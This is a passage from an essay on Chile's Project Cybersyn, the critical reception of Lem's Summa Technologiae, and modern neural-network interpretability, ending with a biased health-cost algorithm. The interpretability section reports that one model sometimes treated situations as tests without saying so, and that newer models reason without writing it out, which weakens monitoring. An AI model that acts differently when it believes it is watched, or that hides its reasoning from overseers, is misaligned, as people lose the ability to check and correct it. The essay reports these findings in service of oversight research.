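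The same five functions recur at every scale, so a plant is part of a company's System 1 but also has five functions of its own. Espejo (2022), the project's Chilean director, recalls in *Cybersyn, big data, variety engineering and governance* that this was hard to apply. The team had to decide whether a finance department could count as System 1, and whether quality control belonged to System 1, 3 or 4. Beer's book did not answer such questions. As Ashby had pointed out, people can simplify the same system in more than one way.

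Beer accepted that an organisation must sometimes sacrifice the needs of one division to those of others. He thought only the top level could settle such conflicts, so he did not promise the lower levels complete freedom.

### Four parts and one computer

By 1968 the three American companies that supplied Chile had installed fewer than 50 computers there. The state computing agency, ECOM, owned four large ones and could spare time on only one for Cybersyn. The team began with an IBM machine, but results took more than 48 hours, so the team moved to a less busy Burroughs machine.

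The team therefore designed a network with many teleprinters and a single computer. The teleprinters, called telex machines, sent typed messages over telephone lines and radio links. Medina's *Project Cybersyn*, an extract adapted from her 2011 book, recounts that the state telecommunications company had in storage 400 telex machines that the previous government had bought but never installed. These machines mattered because Chile was short of foreign currency and the United States was quietly cutting off its credit.

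The telex network, Cybernet, was the only part the government used regularly. Firms could send figures once a day, though the team constantly had to remind managers to send them. Espejo writes that data and reports arrived with a "few days of delay", which the team called "almost real time". Previously, the government had waited about six months for economic statistics.

The equation for the ministry that orders bottles gives a rough idea of how much this improvement mattered. If the ministry's figures are 26 weeks old, correcting more than about 6% of the gap each week causes growing swings. With figures one week old, the limit is 100%. The comparison indicates only the scale of the difference, because national statistics are not factory orders.

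The second part, Cyberstride, was a set of computer programs that checked the figures. Engineers visited plants, drew flow charts of their operations and chose about five indicators for each plant, such as raw materials, energy use and the percentage of workers present. They also decided what range of values was normal for each indicator. In London, the consulting firm Arthur Andersen wrote a temporary version, which produced its first results in March 1972, while Chilean engineers worked on a permanent one.

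CHECO, the third part, was a computer model of the economy for trying out policies before adopting them. It never got beyond the experimental stage. When the team tested it on national statistics, the results were wrong, and Beer and his colleagues blamed the age of the data. They may have been right, but the model itself could also have been wrong, and old data was a convenient explanation for people building a system to supply newer data.

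The fourth part was a hexagonal operations room in Santiago, a successor to the one with wall charts that Beer had set up for managers at his steel mill. It had seven fibreglass chairs in a circle. The designers chose an odd number to prevent tied votes. Each chair had ten large buttons in the armrest so that people who could not type could change the displays. The displays looked like computer screens but were slides projected from behind the wall. When Allende tried the buttons on the last day of 1972, the wrong slides kept appearing because the summer heat had disrupted the electronics. Medina writes that the room never became operational.

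The team planned to connect 30 enterprises by August 1972. In May 1973 Allende told Congress that the system included more than 100 nationalised industries, 26.7% of the total, and that these brought in half of the sector's revenue. The government's own figure counted firms that had joined "to some degree", so fewer may have been sending useful data every day.

### The path of an alarm

Suppose the bottle factory is one of the nationalised firms, 95% of its workers normally come to work, and the engineers have set the lower limit at 91%. (All figures in this example are invented.) Cyberstride's designers called attendance a measure of "social unease", since discontented workers may stay at home. On Monday only 89% turn up. The factory telexes the figure to Santiago, where the computer finds that it is below the limit.

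The software also had to estimate whether a change would last. It used Bayesian forecasting, which assigns probabilities to several explanations and revises them as new figures arrive. Monday's low attendance might be a single bad day, a lasting drop to a new level or the start of a steady decline. Past experience might give these explanations probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%. The three explanations might predict attendance of 95%, 89% and 83% for Tuesday.

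On Tuesday attendance is 90%. If it typically varies by two percentage points around its expected value, this result is about 20 times as likely after a lasting drop as after a single bad day. The probability of a lasting drop therefore rises from 8% to 64%, and if attendance is 90% again on Wednesday, it rises to 97%. The actual programs were more elaborate, but they distinguished between similar explanations and revised their forecasts in a similar way.

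Under Beer's plan, an alarm about low attendance first goes only to the factory's interventor. If he finds that the buses have stopped running and arranges transport, the matter ends there. The engineers set a recovery time for each firm, a choice Beer called "designing freedom". If the interventor has five days and attendance is still low after that, the alarm goes to CORFO's committee for the sector. The committee has its own deadline, say another five days, before CORFO's general management is told.

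If general management cannot solve a factory's problem, higher officials discuss it in the operations room. There, an attendant behind the wall prints the factory's name, the indicator and an arrow pointing up or down on a strip of acrylic tape, and sticks it to a panel. The panel is green for problems at the enterprise level, yellow for the sector and red for the branch of industry above it. The officials may send resources from elsewhere, and CORFO's senior management can intervene if nothing else works.

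If the figures take three days to arrive, general management learns of the absences almost two weeks after they began. A longer recovery time delays help that the interventor may need, but it protects him from interference and gives false alarms time to clear. A hundred firms with five indicators each produce 500 readings a day. If each reading has a 1% chance of falling outside its limits when nothing is wrong, there will be about five false alarms daily, but most will disappear before anyone higher up gets involved.

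Accounts differ on how closely practice followed the plan. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, recalled that his office processed the figures each afternoon and sent the results to CORFO without first alerting the interventors. In a later essay on the operations room, Medina writes that the team did go to the enterprise manager first. Procedures may have changed over time, but if Benadof remembered correctly, firms did not always have the head start on which Beer's claim of autonomy depended.

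### The strike of October 1972

In October 1972 an association of truck owners stopped work to protest a plan for a rival state-owned trucking service. Shopkeepers, bank clerks and professional associations joined in. The strikers wanted to halt the economy, and the government might have fallen if food and fuel had stopped moving.

Flores set up an emergency centre at CORFO with 20 telex machines. Other centres for transport, industry and energy reported to a hub in the presidential palace. About 2,000 messages a day came in from a country more than 5,000 kilometres long. Officials used the messages to find out which roads were blocked, where they still had trucks, and which places most needed fuel or raw materials. Gustavo Silva, who was in charge of energy at CORFO, credited the network with coordinating 200 loyal trucks to counter the effects of a strike by 40,000 drivers.

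The government survived, though the settlement brought three senior military officers into the cabinet. Medina concludes that the network was vital, but her main witnesses had helped to build or run it. Flores and Silva gave their accounts in interviews in 2003, more than thirty years after the strike, and the figure of 2,000 messages is partly Beer's estimate. Herman Schwember, a team member, wrote a letter closer to the event, in November 1972, but he described how much the team's influence had grown rather than how many deliveries got through. Allende soon made Flores minister of the economy, which Flores attributed to his work during the strike.

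This is good evidence that officials relied on and valued the network. Nobody can say whether the government would have fallen without it. Two hundred trucks could replace only a small part of the usual traffic, so the messages probably helped most by directing the few available trucks to urgent deliveries. The strike also tested only the telex machines, since people wrote the messages, read them and decided what to do without needing Cyberstride to filter figures or CHECO to simulate policies.

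After the strike, CORFO used the network to prepare a daily report for the president on production, transport and shortages, based on data a few days old. But Flores became less hopeful. He saw that Cybersyn could not deal with inflation, black-market hoarding, the lack of foreign credit or the falling price of copper. Most of its data covered production, and by Ashby's law it could not offset disturbances that did not appear in its data. Beer instead wanted to extend cybernetics to distribution, consumption and the work of government itself. He later admitted that his model could not adequately represent the changes in economic management under Allende, because they had nothing to do with legal ownership.

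### The coup

In August 1973 the truck drivers stopped work again. The government used the telex network as before, but could not prevent attacks on the trucks, buses and trains still running. By the middle of the month 20 people had died. On 8 September Allende asked the team to move the operations room to the presidential palace. Medina does not know why, but suggests that Allende may have been willing to try anything.

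On 11 September the armed forces overthrew the government. Jets fired rockets at the palace, and Allende was dead by two in the afternoon. Members of the team left CORFO's headquarters carrying documents, and the operations room's chief designer, Gui Bonsiepe, later drove across the Andes with others in his car. Officers tried and failed to understand the system, then dismantled the room. By then Cybersyn had existed for less than two years, and nobody had seen its four parts work together.

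### Big Brother or the people's tool

The project became public in early 1973, and much of the press saw it as a threat. The Chilean magazine *Ercilla* called it Beer's "Big Brother". The right-wing *Qué Pasa* ran a headline saying that the government "controls us by computer". In Britain, *New Scientist* and *Science for People* accused it of being too centralised. Herb Grosch, an American computer expert who had advised Chile's previous government, called the concept "beastly" in a letter to *New Scientist*. He also refused to believe that Beer's team could have built a major new model in a few months with Chile's equipment.

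Grosch was partly right about the model, since CHECO never worked well enough to use. But if so little of the system worked, it could not have controlled much. The figures it collected were about factories, not individuals. An attendance rate of 89% identifies nobody, although a government that wanted to break a strike could use it to find where one was starting.

Beer answered the charge of tyranny by pointing to the recovery times, which were supposed to protect a firm from interference unless its trouble persisted. He called his creations "the people's tools" and wanted workers to control them. He argued that nobody was better qualified to model a plant than someone who had spent his life working there. He also proposed home meters with which television viewers could show how they felt about politicians' speeches. Beer thought this would help the government respond to the public, but his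 opponents understandably thought of Orwell.

Beer answered his critics best when he warned that if others took the system apart and used only some of its tools, those tools could become "instruments of oppression". In 1973 the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa invited him to build similar systems. But this undermines his reply to the critics, because a Chilean factory's freedom depended on a recovery time that engineers in Santiago had chosen. A less tolerant government could have shortened that time to nothing without changing any machinery. The alarm panel in the operations room had a section for problems that had not gone beyond the enterprise, so officials could apparently have watched a manager before his recovery time ran out.

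Medina defends the project's aims. She argues that its balance between local freedom and central intervention resembled Allende's politics. He promised decentralisation and workers' participation, but also said that his government would always favour a centralised economy. She is much more critical of what happened in the factories. Engineers had instructions to work with the workers' committees, but they often talked down to the workers or dealt only with management. Most workers never learned that Cybersyn existed. Beer wanted large buttons in the operations room partly to remove "the girl between themselves and the machinery", meaning the typist, which suggests that he expected the room's users to be men.

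Tomás Kohn, who modelled textile factories for the project, told Beer in April 1973 that he had not met a single manager really motivated by its central idea. People accepted the work as a way to make traditional management more effective, and he feared "a new increase in bureaucracy". One interventor, at a maker of electrical appliances, reported that workers used the figures to calculate bonuses and encourage collective production, but the factory abandoned Cybersyn after he left. This evidence supports a charge of technocracy better than one of central control, because experts designed the system largely without the people it was supposed to empower, and it gave the government little more power over them than it already had.

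Recent scholarship disputes how much attention the project deserves. *Beyond Project Cybersyn* describes it as one episode in Beer's four decades of work in Latin America, which covered at least six countries. UMBAU's *Hidden Histories of Technology and Cybernetics in Latin America* argues that fascination with the operations room has obscured the region's wider engagement with cybernetics. Mariategui (2026) points out that the Chileans Enrique Rivera and Catalina Ossa were already reconstructing one of the room's chairs and recording survivors' memories in 2007, four years before Medina's book. Hunger (2026), more sceptical in the same online discussion, called Cybersyn a "(much needed) imaginary" and asked whether cybernetics had ever been more than an academic pursuit, since much of computing grew out of ordinary bureaucracy. Cybersyn did help the government during the October strike,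 which partly answers his question, but that help came from a set of teleprinters.

*Other worlds* (2025) imagines what might have followed the project. It fine-tuned language models on the words of Allende and Beer, interviewed the simulated men and generated five-year plans from 1973 to the present. It aims to inspire readers, not to find out whether planned economies work. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) is more useful for judging the real project. It argues that Cybersyn never proved that anyone could optimise a national economy from the centre, but that it matters because it treated planning as feedback, with local data, selective alarms and human decisions.

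### How much of it was a black box

Cybersyn's staff in Santiago could treat a factory as one of Ashby's black boxes. Their computer received about five numbers a day from it, and they didn't need to follow what happened on the shop floor. But engineers had visited the plant and drawn its flow chart before deciding which numbers to watch, and the people who worked there still knew how it ran. The staff in Santiago ignored the details to save attention, whereas Lem expected designers not to understand their regulator because nobody had ever drawn a plan of it.

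Cyberstride was not opaque in his sense either. Engineers could explain why they had chosen a limit, and anyone who knew the statistical method could recalculate an alarm, as in the example of the absent workers. Most managers and workers did not understand the system, but training might have changed that. Even the officials would have had trouble with the framed diagram of Beer's model on the operations room wall, which the team called "Staffy" and visitors found confusing.

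Readable rules can still be bad. In *Rethinking algorithmic regulation*, Medina (2015) compares Cybersyn with a procedure the publisher Tim O'Reilly recommended to governments: choose a goal, measure results as they happen, use algorithms to adjust what the government does, and check periodically whether the algorithms work. The Chileans started on every step except the last, which the coup left them little opportunity to carry out. Nobody therefore knows how often Cyberstride raised false alarms or missed real trouble.

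Lem's economic regulator searched for measures and carried them out, including some whose effects nobody understood. Cyberstride only indicated where to look, and people had to find the cause and choose a remedy. This design is close to what Lem would have allowed, with machines for particular tasks, a simulator for experiments and people making the decisions. Cybersyn was a small, unfinished trial of Beer's method of managing by feedback and exceptions, so it provides almost no evidence about what would happen if a machine governed.

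It also provides little evidence about Lem's prediction that human controllers would lose control. Lem expected them to become helpless because the machine would consider more factors than they could, but Cyberstride considered far fewer than any competent manager. *Beer's ideas* quotes a story about the manager of a cement factory who discovered that he might run out of coal, travelled to the mine and solved the problem. Several days later, Cybersyn warned him of a possible coal shortage.

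## How Lem's forecasts have been judged, 1964–2026

Critics have argued about *Summa Technologiae* since it came out, mostly over whether its future technologies were realistic. Only a few have asked whether Lem was right about machines that govern or machines that nobody understands.

### Kołakowski's review and the 1965 discussion

The philosopher Leszek Kołakowski, a former party loyalist whose critics now called him a "revisionist", reviewed the book in the literary monthly *Twórczość* in November 1964. According to Majewski, he complained that Lem mixed solid information with fantasy, so that ideas about the distant future sounded as practical as a plan for a new bridge over the Vistula. He wrote that Poles dreamed of humbler technology, such as a reliable telephone line from Warsaw to its suburbs, lifts that ran for weeks without breaking down and glue that stuck. He also called Lem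 a brilliant ideologist of "scientist technocracy", meaning someone who believes that every real human problem has a technological solution, even if people never find it.

Lem replied in 1965, when the journal *Studia Filozoficzne* published a discussion of the book. He said he was an ideologist of technocracy only in the way that a person in a dinghy in the middle of the sea is an ideologist of oars and sails. He acknowledged that he had kept repeating that the only cure for technology was another technology, but said this was a fact he felt no enthusiasm for.

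The technocrat label fits Lem's remark about cures better than his writing on government. Leś (2015), in *Summa technologiae odnaleziona w przekładzie*, points out that Lem warned against mechanised power just as he had warned against bureaucratic power in *Dialogues*. A technocrat in Kołakowski's sense would try to replace a bad ruling machine with a better one, but Lem objected to even the best machine because people want to choose their society's goals themselves.

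*Kołakowski i Lem* (Kolwas 2010) reconstructs a stronger objection, made by Kołakowski. Lem thought that religions regulated societies badly because experience could not correct their beliefs. Kołakowski argued that a ruling machine also needs starting principles, such as keeping the standard of living high, and that experience cannot show these are the right ones. Experience also cannot correct the reasons people give for refusing to let the machine rule. Kołakowski called both the principles and the reasons "unconditional" values and considered them metaphysical, so by Lem's own standard they ought to be as harmful as religious doctrines.

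This objection is right about Lem's main reason for rejecting machine rule. No statistics could refute someone who would rather take part in decisions than live well without taking part. But the objection does little to weaken Lem's position, because he had himself compared morality to geometry, in which people choose the axioms. It shows only that he could not reject the machine on scientific grounds alone. Kołakowski concluded that Lem was a philosopher in spite of himself.

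Another participant in the 1965 discussion, Wacław Mejbaum, attacked the idea of black boxes. Lem said Mejbaum's radicalism astonished him and called the argument an almost frontal attack on modern cybernetics. That may be accurate, since Ashby treated even a bicycle as a black box, but the argument could still be right. Lem's own example of the steel mill gives a good reason to distrust a machine that nobody can question about its actions.

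In the same reply, Lem admitted that his book assumed "maximally rational" people and cultures, although history offered few examples of either. The admission weakens his prediction that people will learn to obey a machine adviser because its advice keeps proving best. Less rational people might ignore good advice for generations, or obey an adviser that was usually wrong.

### The successes Lem claimed

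Lem added an afterword, "Twenty Years Later", to the fourth edition in 1984. His essay "Thirty Years Later" appeared in the magazine *Wiedza i Życie* in 1991, after Kołakowski reprinted his own review unchanged. By then companies were building virtual reality equipment, and Lem argued that this was the "phantomatics" he had described in 1964, a technology of illusions that people cannot tell from reality. Kolwas recounts that Lem cited a company that forbade its employees to drive for half an hour after using its driving simulator.

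Kołakowski replied that perfect illusions still did not exist, and that he had never denied that illusions would improve. He also mocked Lem for wanting more admiration. In 1996 Lem conceded that he had "sinned with triumphalism". He compared the virtual reality of the day to a steam-driven three-wheeler from 1769, and his phantomatics to a new Mercedes.

Virtual reality is a poor test of what Lem wrote about government by machines, though both men treated it as a test of the whole book. Engineers can build a convincing headset without anyone changing how a country makes decisions. Kolwas concludes more modestly that virtual reality shows that Lem's questions about future technology are about the real world. That answers Kołakowski's complaint about fantasy but does not make any other forecast more accurate.

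Lem reviewed his forecasts again in three essay collections between 1996 and 2000. *The Cassandra Syndrome, or How Not to Be a Prophet* (Swirski 2022) lists further successes Lem claimed there, including search engines, biocomputing and the adaptability of the human brain. Machine government does not appear in that list, or in Majewski's and Kolwas's accounts of the 1991 essay. Lem's later remark about the collapse of the communist command economy comes closest, but it concerned *Dialogues* and an economy run by ministries.

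Biocomputing has borne out only the weakest form of Lem's suggestion that engineers might grow a regulator from living cells. In 1994 the computer scientist Leonard Adleman used DNA to find a route through seven points, which took about a week of laboratory work. This was computing with biological material, but it was far from a colony of cells that regulates an economy.

### Readers of the English translation

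The media scholar Joanna Zylinska published the first complete English translation of *Summa* in 2013. Lem.pl quotes *New Scientist*'s amazement at "how much Lem got right or even predicted". Literary scholars writing in *Science Fiction Studies* that year were more reserved. As Leś reports, N. Katherine Hayles, who co-edited the series in which the translation appeared, preferred the fables of *The Cyberiad*. She suggested that Lem's restraint in *Summa* had built up pressure that his imagination released in the fables. Her judgement concerns Lem's imagination more than his accuracy. Her preference suits the subject of ruling machines, since the fables describe people whom the essays in *Summa* treat as statistics, but Lem's argument about human controllers is in *Summa*.

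Paweł Frelik observed that Lem avoided politics in *Summa* and preferred to express his political sympathies in fiction. That may be true of most of the book, but not of the sections on governing machines, where Lem discusses whether the owners of a steel mill would let its machine nationalise it, and what Congress did to President Kennedy's proposals.

David Wittenberg's criticism applies better to these sections. He thinks Lem never decides when a resemblance between two things shows that they are the same kind of thing. Lem's claim that complex societies need ever closer regulation depends on a resemblance between a society and a living body. But a country can survive a deep slump, while a body dies if its temperature rises by a few degrees.

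In "The Book No One Read" (*Nautilus*, 2014), the science writer Lee Billings finds in Lem's book the paradox that, to keep control of our fate, we must yield our agency to far more powerful minds, which we may be unable to understand. He bases this on Lem's argument that science will produce more information than human brains can handle, so a civilisation must automate the growth of knowledge or risk decline.

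That argument is about research, and it does not follow that machines should also make a society's decisions. Lem insists elsewhere that people should make them. His pages on the Coordinators come closer to the paradox, but the people in them lose control gradually, without choosing to, and never get it back. Billings also criticises Lem for having faith that humanity will meet such a future heroically, citing a speech by GOLEM, Lem's fictional supercomputer. The chapter on machine intelligence gives little support for this reading, since it ends with humanity as an obedient child.

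### The same pages before and after deep learning

Majewski, whose study first appeared in Polish in 2007, thinks the chapter on machine intelligence has aged worst because computers developed in a completely different direction. He calls phones and tablets "nearly" what Lem meant by black boxes, since only experts understand them. But they fall far short of Lem's own standard, because engineers collectively understand how they work.

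Majewski also writes that rule by a strictly rational machine would end in disaster because people are irrational and the number of factors is practically infinite. Lem's examples support only the second reason. In the story of the two medicines, harm occurs even though everyone behaves sensibly. Majewski's reading of the chapter's closing pages is better supported. He finds in them a description of power that no person holds, since the machines have no ambitions of their own.

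In *Existential Technologies*, an essay that cites work from 2025, Konior finds the same chapter far more relevant. She writes that Lem's "gnostic machines", which produce scientific theories, arguably already exist as deep learning, in which layered neural networks learn from examples. One of her cases is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins.

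She relies on the passage about a theory of society that arrives as a system of equations too long for anyone to use. It supports her only in part. In Lem's example, people cannot use the machine's answer, whereas AlphaFold's answer is a shape that any biologist can look at and compare with laboratory measurements. People cannot follow how the program reached it. "The Black Box" would have suited her purpose better, although it does not fit exactly either. Lem wrote that the designer would not know the function linking inputs to outputs. The builders of a neural network have that whole function as a list of numbers, but still cannot explain why the network gives a particular answer.

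Konior departs further from Lem's text on government. She uses "cryptocracy" to mean handing too much responsibility to machines, while Lem used it to mean rule by hidden measures. She also connects his remark about Polyphemus's cave with machines that arrange love and reproduction. In the book, the remark concludes the account of machines that manage an economy. Lem did not forecast matchmaking by machines there, though the idea can be extended to it.

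An undated blog post, *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, credits Lem with anticipating "the deep learning revolution". Its evidence is his remark that evolution constructs philosophers, while design constructs only philosophies. The blogger inserted the word "design". The passage ends the book. In it, Lem compares the chemical language of living things with human language and does not mention machine intelligence. Other pages support the claim better, since Lem did expect engineers to obtain complex regulators without drawing a blueprint. But deep learning differs from evolution, because the training program calculates in which direction to change each number in the network, while evolution depends on random changes that happen to be useful.

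In *Stanisław Lem's Visions of a Technological Future* (2022), Polak and Krzanowski write that Lem foresaw the future of information technology better than most scientific experts. To establish this, someone would have to collect experts' forecasts from the 1960s and score them by the same rules as Lem's.

### How to score an old forecast

Swirski argues that judging forecasts properly requires forecasters to publish unambiguous predictions with reasonable deadlines, and readers to count the failures as well as the successes. To show why this matters, he cites a 1927 article by the magazine publisher Hugo Gernsback, which correctly predicted that television would change everyday life but wrongly predicted that cancer would disappear within twenty years. If 20 of a book's 100 forecasts come true, an admirer can quote ten of those 20 and make the author look infallible.

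Forecasters who state probabilities can receive a numerical score. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the usual one in 1950. For a yes-or-no question it is

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it does not. Lem gave hardly any dates and no probabilities, and he wrote at the start of *Summa* that his subjects were conceivable, however slight the chance that they would come about. Taken literally, this would count against him when he was right. If he had given virtual reality a 5% chance, its arrival would have earned him a dismal 0.90.

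Swirski concludes that Lem was not a futurologist in any scientific sense and was more interested in the conceptual limits of science. That is fair, although some of Swirski's tests are too strict. He argues that Lem did not predict cloning because he never mentioned an Argentine company that clones polo ponies, a test that no general forecast could pass.

Lem's statements about opaque and governing machines are also of different kinds, and a single score would hide this.

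| What Lem wrote | Kind of statement | How to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers will obtain complex regulators without a blueprint | Forecast | Look at how engineers build them |
| They may use living cells or chemical solutions | Suggestion about materials | Look at what the machines are made of |
| Coordinators "will emerge and grow" | Forecast without a date | Events can confirm it but never refute it |
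| A regulator lowers the birth rate through two medicines | Thought experiment | Check whether the result follows from the assumptions |
| A ruling machine is possible but undesirable | Warning and value judgement | Weigh the reasons |
| People keep the final say but learn to obey | Conditional forecast | Look at what people do when they have a better adviser |

The Coordinators are the hardest to score. Software that helps to balance a country's electricity supply could count as one because it manages distribution for a region, though a stricter definition would also require that no human controller can judge its results.

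A warning is also difficult to score because people may act on it. Few computers failed on 1 January 2000, partly because programmers had spent years correcting the dates in old software. The lack of a ruling machine therefore does not show that Lem's worry was unfounded, nor is it evidence of his influence. Billings found that very few of the technologists at the 2007 conference knew the book or its author.

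Lem's suggestion about materials failed, though admirers can easily overlook this. Konior describes many of Lem's machines as independent of any particular material and says that computers now seem the obvious candidates. But Lem's own example in "The Black Box" was a colony of ciliates, whereas engineers have since built their opaque machines from ordinary digital chips. Konior quotes Lem's joke that a caveman asked about future technology would expect "huge, magnificently hewn stones". Lem made a similar mistake by extrapolating from the experiments with ponds and colloids in 1950s cybernetics.

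Hindsight also changes how readers interpret Lem's words. Majewski applied "black box" to phones and Konior applied it to neural networks, each choosing a prominent technology of the time. Finding out what Lem had read is one way to guard against this. The research behind *Cybernetyczne przygody Stanisława Lema*, a talk from May 2025, aims to do so and examines what kind of cybernetics Lem studied and how he understood it.

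Lem borrowed some of his ideas. Leś notes that Lem praised a 1990s book on evolving machines but complained that it had come out thirty years after his own, apparently overlooking that the book built on an essay Samuel Butler wrote in 1863. Dubarle had also written about machines that govern sixteen years before *Summa*. Lem's most original contribution was his account of controllers who keep their posts but lose their influence, although Wiener had anticipated part of it.

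## Learning machines that set prices, scores and taxes

As Lem expected, engineers now make machines without a blueprint, by training neural networks. A neural network performs a long series of simple calculations. Each unit, called a neuron, multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. Engineers choose how the neurons connect but not the weights, which start as random numbers.

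Training changes the weights to reduce errors on examples. Suppose a very small network predicts how many hundred extra crates customers will order from the bottle factory by multiplying the number of hot days in a week by a single weight, *w*. The weight is 2, there were 3 hot days and customers ordered 9 hundred extra crates. The network predicts 6, so the squared error is 9. The slope of this error with respect to the weight is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18, which means that a larger weight would reduce the error. The training program subtracts a small multiple of the slope:

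*w* (new) = 2 − 0.01 × (−18) = 2.18.

The prediction improves to 6.54, and the program moves on to the next example. A large language model learns the same way, with billions of weights and an error that measures how badly it predicted the next piece of text.

The makers of such a model can repeat every calculation behind an answer and still be unable to explain why the model gave it. The bottle factory's single weight is easy to understand because it is the number of extra orders per hot day. But in a large network, the effect of each weight depends on many others, and training adjusts them to reduce error whether or not anyone can understand the result.

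People also call systems opaque for other reasons, which Jenna Burrell of the University of California, Berkeley, distinguished in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016). A company may keep its program secret, but a court can order it to disclose the code. A bank that refuses to explain why it rejected a loan, for example, may be hiding a short rule. Readers may lack the training to follow code, but an expert can explain it to them. Big software systems are hard to follow because of their scale, although somebody wrote each part for a purpose. A learned model would remain opaque even if its owner published everything and every citizen could program.

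### Reading the neurons

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained network is doing. An obvious first step is to find what makes each neuron fire, or produce a large output. For years the results were discouraging. One neuron in a well-known image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and a 2023 OpenAI project could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure. The leading explanation, superposition, was that networks with more concepts than neurons pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. Many researchers therefore trained a second network to separate the concepts and studied that one instead.

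In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that the field had misread its evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and started the OpenAI project, counts a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. In preliminary audits of one open model, roughly 90% of these halves had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Much of the apparent muddle arose because neurons' jobs grew during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and admits that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

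Other work supports part of this. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found that a model's workings can be described as compactly with neurons as with the features a second network extracts. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron outputs in the specialised parts of a model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also gave another model written descriptions of neurons, and it could distinguish passages that made a neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy.

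In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron adds the name John both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It seems to have two jobs when judged by its inputs, but only one when judged by its output. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented something related to the fact.

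Describing every neuron in a model is still far from explaining its answers. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in error. Between the smallest and largest models in Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token (a word or part of a word) fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even with a perfect label for every neuron, someone would have to make sense of about 286,000 labels for a single token. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) also points out that outsiders do not know whether Goodfire's methods work on the laboratories' closed models.

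Plausible explanations can also be false. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several standard methods produce convincing explanations even of networks whose weights are still random. Their title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of a dead salmon's brain scan found signs that the fish was responding to human emotions. Goodfire's prediction test partly guards against this, because an invented description is unlikely to predict when a neuron fires.

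### Whether the opacity is permanent

The opacity of single neurons seems largely a matter of effort. The rise from 1.7% to 90% overstates the progress because the two figures come from different models and measures, but better tools could not have produced it if neurons were meaningless. It is much less certain that anyone will understand a whole large network, and the leading laboratories have lowered their aims. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025 that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now concentrates on catching misbehaviour and tracing its causes.

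Partial understanding of a model can help people check it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an internal state in words and another to reconstruct the state from the description. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, these descriptions showed that it sometimes treated a situation as a test without saying so. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained to detect it.

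New models are becoming harder to supervise in another way. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people supervising them can read it. But according to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

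Training also does little to reward models for being understandable. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) makes this argument about mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. The proof has 166 pages and 616,000 lines of computer-checked code. Gamburd presumes that people can still read it, but expects later proofs that nobody could follow in a lifetime, because a proof checker rewards clear and incomprehensible proofs equally. Developers could reward clarity too, so the opacity of future machines is partly a choice.

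### A health score that predicted cost

Some automated systems that rely on correlations have already done harm, and researchers can sometimes find the cause without knowing how a system reaches its answers. Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues did this in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), which Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. Obermeyer's team studied a commercial score that American health systems used to choose patients for programmes with extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, scores of this type covered about 200 million people a year.

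The programmes were meant for the patients who needed the most care, but the score predicted how much a patient would cost. Suppose, using invented figures, that two patients are equally ill, but one can easily get to a clinic and costs $10,000 a year, while the other often cannot and costs $7,000. A score that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the second patient lower. Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally ill White patients. Like Lem's birth-rate machine, the score used a correlation without information about what caused it.

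The researchers compared scores with medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital. The hospital's system automatically selected patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the gap disappeared. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

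According to Chicago Booth, the business school, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a target that combined predicted costs with predicted illness. The new target reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

The harm came from choosing to predict cost, which was a poor stand-in for need because access to care was unequal. A formula simple enough to print on the patient's letter would have done the same damage if it predicted cost. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that ordinary accuracy tests would not have helped either, because cost was measured well. Secrecy probably delayed the discovery, since outside researchers can seldom obtain a commercial score along with its inputs and data on the patients' later health.

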